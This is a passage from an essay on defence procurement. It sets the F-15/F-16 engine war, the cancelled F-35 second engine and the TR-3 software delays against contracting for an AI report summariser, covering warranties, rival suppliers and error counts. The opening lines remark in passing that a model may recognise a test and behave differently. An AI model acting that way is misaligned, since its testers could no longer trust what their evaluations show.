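But a model's faults are harder to reproduce than a torpedo's. Lockwood could measure a hole in a net, and testers could use a crane to repeat the same impact until the cause was clear. The summariser may not repeat an error when an analyst reruns the same reports, and even if it does, there may be no broken part to find. Unlike a torpedo, a model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

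On the other hand, repeating a model's work is far cheaper than live-testing a torpedo. The Navy could at least cite cost as a reason to limit live tests, since each one destroyed a $10,000 torpedo. At the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a summary costs about nine cents before any reasoning tokens, so 1,000 attempts at one summary would cost about $90, and software can check each for the missing rating.

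The men who used these weapons could also tell when the weapons had failed. A submarine crew could watch a torpedo reach a ship and not explode, and a rifleman knew when his rifle jammed. The commander gets no such signal when a reliability rating is missing.

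## Engine transitions: the F100, its rival and the F-35

By 1975 the US Air Force depended on one company, Pratt & Whitney, for the engines of both its new fighters. The F-15 had two F100 engines and the F-16 had one. The F100 was light and very powerful, and pilots loved how the F-15 flew with it, but it stalled in flight and its parts wore out early, so the Air Force paid for a rival engine. A generation later, the Defense Department cancelled a rival engine for the F-35.

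Robert Drewes's *The Air Force and the Great Engine War* (1987) is a detailed account of the earlier episode. Drewes generally admires how the Air Force handled it, but he also gives Pratt's side.

### An engine that met its specification

A jet engine stalls when disturbed airflow makes it falter for a moment. In a "stall stagnation" the airflow does not recover, and the pilot has to shut the engine down and restart it. F-15 engines had stagnated 223 times by July 1977. The F-15 had two engines and could land on one, as had happened 50 times by early 1979, but the F-16 had only one engine. To avoid stagnations, pilots moved the throttle gently and mechanics turned the engines down, so the Air Force got less performance than it had paid for.

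Turbine blades also cracked from heat, and a broken blade could destroy the engine. Mechanics looked inside 557 engines with a fibre-optic probe and rejected 23% of them.

Much of the wear came from how pilots flew. Each time a pilot pushes the throttle from idle to full power and back, the engine's metal heats and cools, which weakens it. The specification assumed 1,765 of these cycles in 3,000 hours. In November 1979 the Air Force projected 10,360 cycles in only 2,000 hours, nearly nine times as many per hour. The F100 responded so well that pilots had invented new manoeuvres and were practising them constantly.

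Pratt's lawyers argued that the engine met its specification, so the Air Force would have to pay extra for changes. They had a point, and in 1975 the Air Force had even given up a clause requiring Pratt to correct deficiencies, as part of settling the company's financial claims. The Air Force might also have foreseen the wear. The division that had hired Pratt in 1970 ordered a bomber engine from General Electric (GE) four months later, and that contract did include a durability requirement because other engines had suffered this kind of damage.

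The program's manager, General Benjamin Bellis, had also relaxed the engine's qualification test in 1973, because a failure would have delayed the F-15. He lowered the test speed from Mach 2.3 to Mach 2.2 and raised the altitude slightly, which cut the air pressure at the engine's inlet by about 30%. The engine passed the original test six months later. Drewes thinks relaxing the test did not hide the later faults, which is plausible because the test emphasised long running at high speed, not repeated throttle movements.

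A good summariser could cause the intelligence staff the same problem. Their contract covers up to 600 reports a night in English. If the summaries are good, other offices will start sending foreign-language intercepts, and the supplier can truthfully say that these were not in the specification. The staff should compare the specification with the logs every few months and agree in advance on a price for extending it.

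### Paying for a rival

GE wanted to adapt its bomber engine for fighters, but the Air Force had no money set aside for this. Air Force staff eventually found $41 million in unspent funds that Congress had given the Navy for a different engine. The Air Force got $33 million of it, and in March 1979 hired GE to fly the adapted engine in an F-16 within 30 months. Congress also appropriated $82.5 million, according to *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109*. Pratt complained that GE was getting about 90% of the program's funds, but Pratt was already receiving hundreds of millions of dollars to improve the F100.

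A month after GE's contract, strikes began at two of Pratt's suppliers. The Air Force ran so short of engines that it borrowed some from F-15s in the repair shop to fly new F-15s out of the factory. The strikes united its generals behind a second source. In 1983 the Air Force asked both companies to bid for about 2,000 engines over six years, and to quote prices for supplying all, three quarters, half and a quarter of the order.

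GE's engine, later called the F110, won most of the first competitive order on 3 February 1984. But the Air Force had already ordered 120 engines from Pratt for that year, so Pratt still sold more in total:

| Purchase | GE | Pratt & Whitney |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive order, fiscal 1985 | 120 engines (75%) | 40 engines (25%) |
| The same, plus the earlier order | 120 engines (43%) | 160 engines (57%) |
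| Competitive order, fiscal 1986 | 54% | 46% |

Pratt nearly lost the entire first order. For anything less than the whole order, it priced its warranty at about three times what the Air Force expected the covered repairs to cost. GE's warranty got cheaper as GE's share of the order shrank.

The Air Force had demanded three kinds of warranty. The engine had to be free of defects for three years or 1,000 flight hours. The hottest parts had to last eight years or 3,000 cycles, and the contractor had to repair or replace any engine that fell below 98% of its thrust or burned more than 105% of its specified fuel. The contractor also had to guarantee a limit on how often mechanics would need to remove engines between 1989 and 1995.

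| | F100 in the 1970s | F110 and improved F100, about 1985 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stalls | 9 per 1,000 engine flying hours in early 1976, 4.1 by late 1977 | The Air Force could not provoke a stagnation in the F110 |
| Life of the hottest parts | Major inspection after 900 cycles, later 1,350 | Warranty for 3,000 cycles |
| Throttle | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Support costs | Baseline | About 50% lower (forecast) |

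The right-hand column consists of test results, promises and a forecast, since the new engines had hardly entered service when Drewes finished his study.

### Competition or maturing technology

The fall in stalls from 9 to 4.1 can't be due to the rival engine, because it happened more than a year before GE had a contract. Engineers also understood throttle cycles much better by 1980 than in 1970. RAND's *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* (Camm and Glennan, 1993) lists low technological risk first among four reasons for the improved engines' success. Both companies made small changes to existing engines rather than inventing new ones.

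But a fix can exist without reaching the customer. Air Force officials once met secretly with Pratt's engineers at an Atlanta airport hotel because they believed arguments over business terms were keeping good solutions from reaching the Air Force. Pratt also backed out of what the generals thought was a deal to share the cost of a digital engine control. Then, in December 1982, with the competition approaching, it offered nearly 2,300 engines with guarantees it had refused in 1977 and 1978.

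Better engines were therefore probably possible because the technology had matured, and competition probably led Pratt to offer one so soon and on such terms. Drewes gives competition more credit, but he concedes that in the mid-1980s it was too early for a final judgment.

The savings are harder to measure. The Air Force expected to save about $3 billion on 3,000 engines, but critics thought it would buy closer to 1,400. If savings shrink in proportion, that leaves $1.4 billion, about 12 times the $115.5 million of early funding for GE. This ratio overstates the return on the competition because it leaves out later development and the cost of supporting two engines. In 2007 GAO told Congress that the competition had saved about 30% on purchases and 21% over the engines' lives. Figures like these compare what the Air Force paid with an unverifiable estimate of what Pratt would have charged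 without a competitor.

Spare parts allow a more direct comparison. Pratt offered the Air Force a nozzle assembly for $2,469, and a small company offered the same part for $1,395, or 43% less.

GE's F110 was also an unusually cheap rival. In 1981 President Reagan revived the B-1 bomber, whose engine had the same core, so the bomber program paid for many of the F110's tools, manuals and repair facilities. The colonel who ran the engine program said the F110 would not have been competitive without these savings.

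### The F-35 and its cancelled second engine

The Defense Department started buying F-35s in 2007, when flight testing had barely begun. Producing and fielding a system before its development and testing are finished is called concurrency. It gets aircraft to users earlier and keeps the factory busy, but any fault that testers find later is already in the aircraft the department has bought. In 2013 the program expected to spend about $1.7 billion fixing those aircraft. Frank Kendall, then the Pentagon's acting head of acquisition, had called starting production so early "acquisition malpractice".

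When a supplier changes a hosted model, users have to redo the work they have built around it, even though there is no aircraft to take apart. Suppose 20 headquarters adapt their prompts to a new version before anyone has finished testing it, and the supplier then replaces the weights to fix a fault. If each has to repeat the 83 hours of prompt work, they will spend 1,660 hours in total, compared with 83 if one headquarters had tested the version first.

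The F-35 was supposed to have two interchangeable engines, Pratt's F135 and the F136 from GE and Rolls-Royce. *Thinking About an "Engine War"* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) reported that the earlier engine war was becoming a template for this contest. Supporters in Congress expected lower prices and a more responsive Pratt. They also worried that a fault in a single engine type could ground most of the country's fighters. GAO estimated in 2007 that savings of roughly 10% to 12% would repay the remaining investment. That was about half the savings it attributed to the earlier competition.

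Defense Secretary Robert Gates objected that the department would bear definite costs for uncertain savings. It had spent about $3 billion on the F136 and expected to need another $2.9 billion before real competition could start. It would then have had to support two sets of parts and mechanics. The department ended the contract in April 2011.

If competition saved 10%, the department would have to spend $29 billion on engines and their upkeep to recover $2.9 billion, or $14.5 billion if it saved 20%. Either total was plausible for a fleet of more than 2,000 aircraft over several decades, so the F136 had a reasonable financial case. But the savings would have come years after Gates had to find the money.

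Pratt's record since then gives some support to the case for the F136. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) reports that Pratt delivered every engine late in 2024 and still earned millions of dollars in incentive fees. A second engine would not have prevented the delays at Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft and also earned incentive fees despite delivering late. All 110 F-35s delivered that year were late, by 238 days on average, according to Forecast International's *A Sobering Report on the DoD’s Largest Weapons Program* (2025).

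The F135 also runs harder than its designers planned, because the aircraft's electronics need more cooling than the specification allowed for. In 2023 GAO estimated that the extra wear would cost $38 billion over the fleet's life. The department considered new engines from both GE and Pratt, then chose to upgrade the F135's core instead. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: ‘Action Needed’ to Solve F-35 Block 4 Issues* gives a date of around 2033 for the upgrade, and some improvements to the aircraft have to wait for it. Competition doesn't protect a buyer who gives both suppliers the wrong specification. The F136 might have needed a similar upgrade, since its designers worked to the same cooling requirement.

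### Technology Refresh 3

The F-35's computer upgrade is an example of concurrency in software. Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) gives the aircraft new processors, memory and cockpit displays, which later upgrades need. It was due in April 2023, but Defense One (2025) reports that software problems led the Pentagon to pause deliveries for a year. Deliveries resumed in July 2024. *F-35 deliveries resume, but upgrade delays have ripple effects* (Losey, 2024) quotes a general who warned, "Don’t think that the TR-3 problems are over."

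The factory had switched to the new computers before the software for them worked, and the department had agreed to accept the aircraft with "truncated" software. To stop the new computers from crashing, developers switched off some combat functions that older F-35s already had. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter in the operational test office's annual report of March 2026, reports that 158 TR-3 aircraft had been delivered by the end of September 2025, none of them ready for combat. These aircraft could not simply go back to the old software, because the program maintains separate software for each set of hardware.

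One argument for accepting the jets was that pilots could train in an unfinished F-35 but not in one stored at the factory. But the accepted jets also counted in the fleet's readiness figures. GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US F-35s could fly at least one of their missions 44% of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67% in 2021. Air Force officials blamed the decline in 2025 partly on new jets with unfinished software, as well as on scarce parts and corrosion.

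The program also releases software for its older TR-2 aircraft in short cycles, much as the Software Acquisition Pathway recommends. DOT&E compares the last three versions:

| Version | Rounds planned | Rounds needed | Release | All planned functions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | 5 months late | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | On time | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | Over 30 months late and unfinished in September 2025 | No |

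In fiscal 2025, testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many about functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E concludes that the program did too little regression testing. Short cycles speed up delivery only if each round leaves fewer faults than the last, and a team can't know whether that is happening unless it reruns old tests.

Lockheed planned to deliver combat-capable TR-3 aircraft during 2026, three years late. Older aircraft also need the new hardware, and *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) describes the first F-35Bs that a Navy repair centre converted. The department and Lockheed have proposed a ten-year framework for another 850 US jets, which is not yet a contract, according to Airforce Technology's *US and Lockheed Martin set out 10-year framework for F-35 production*.

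### When a second supplier helps

A second supplier helps only under certain conditions, and AI models meet some of them better than engines did.

| Condition | F100 and F110 | F135 and F136 | Two AI models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The buyer can swap them | Yes, though mostly when ordering new aircraft | Yes, by design | Text in and text out is easy; prompts, tools and authorizations are not |
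| Both suppliers stay in the market | The Air Force split its orders | Only with another $2.9 billion | Commercial customers pay for the models, but not for copies on classified networks |
| Someone pays to test and support both | The Air Force, with help from the bomber program | The department refused | Usually nobody yet |

The Air Force rarely switched an F-16 from one engine to the other after delivery, so competition gave it more leverage over new orders than over aircraft it already had. A headquarters could benefit more from a second AI model because it can move tonight's reports to the other supplier without physical changes, provided the other model already has a tested prompt and an authorization. The modular architecture that Hegseth ordered covers the connection, but not the tested prompt or the authorization.

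OpenAI already has several rivals, so governments don't need to create one the way the Air Force did for Pratt. The difficulty is keeping a rival ready on the secret network. The summariser costs $3.60 a night, so a quarter of its work would bring in about $330 a year, and no company will maintain a classified copy for that. The department would have to pool orders from many headquarters, or pay a rival a fee to stay ready regardless of how much it is used.

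The department could also do as the Air Force did and ask each supplier to quote prices for a full, half and quarter share before choosing any of them. It would then spot an all-or-nothing bid like Pratt's before it depended on the bidder. If no supplier offers a reasonable price for a quarter share, a good fallback may be worth more than a second contract.

### When a warranty helps

The engine warranties relied on things mechanics could count or measure, such as cycles, thrust and fuel. Even so, Drewes worried that the Air Force, unlike the airlines, had no office to pursue claims. Some members of Congress suggested buying the engines without warranties.

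Software failures are easier to miss. F-35 pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, but DOT&E reports that the maintenance system can't log these resets automatically and that pilots underreport them. The official figures therefore overstate reliability, and a warranty based on them would pay out too rarely.

Someone also has to decide who is responsible for a failure. The F-35 program paid Lockheed fees for keeping aircraft fully mission capable, and the contract allowed both sides to adjust the mission capable rate for causes outside Lockheed's control, such as maintenance the services had put off. GAO found that these adjustments moved Lockheed into a higher fee band in 19 of 39 periods between 2020 and 2023. Lockheed collected over $55 million, when it would have earned about $30 million on the unadjusted rates. GAO thought the individual adjustments appeared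 valid under the contract, but they did not make the aircraft any more ready.

The program has since tied the fees to the supply of parts, which Lockheed controls more directly. GAO objects that these fees do not reward good maintenance, although Lockheed manages much of it. A measure the supplier fully controls is fair, but it may not closely match what the buyer needs.

The summariser's supplier could make the same kind of adjustment. In 30 nights it writes 1,200 summaries, and the contract's limit of one in 200 allows six critical errors. Suppose the staff find 12. The supplier blames four on illegible scans and three on a prompt that the headquarters wrote. By its own count that leaves five, which is within the limit, although the commander received 12 faulty summaries.

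The staff can check some of these claims with little effort by rerunning each of the 12 summaries ten times, with clean text and a prompt the supplier has approved. But if an error disappears, the supplier may be right, or the error may be too rare to show up in ten attempts.

The contract could also use both counts. The supplier would lose its fee only for errors that the staff can trace to the model. But if the total stayed above a higher limit, say ten errors a month for two months in a row, the headquarters could end the contract without penalty, whoever was to blame.
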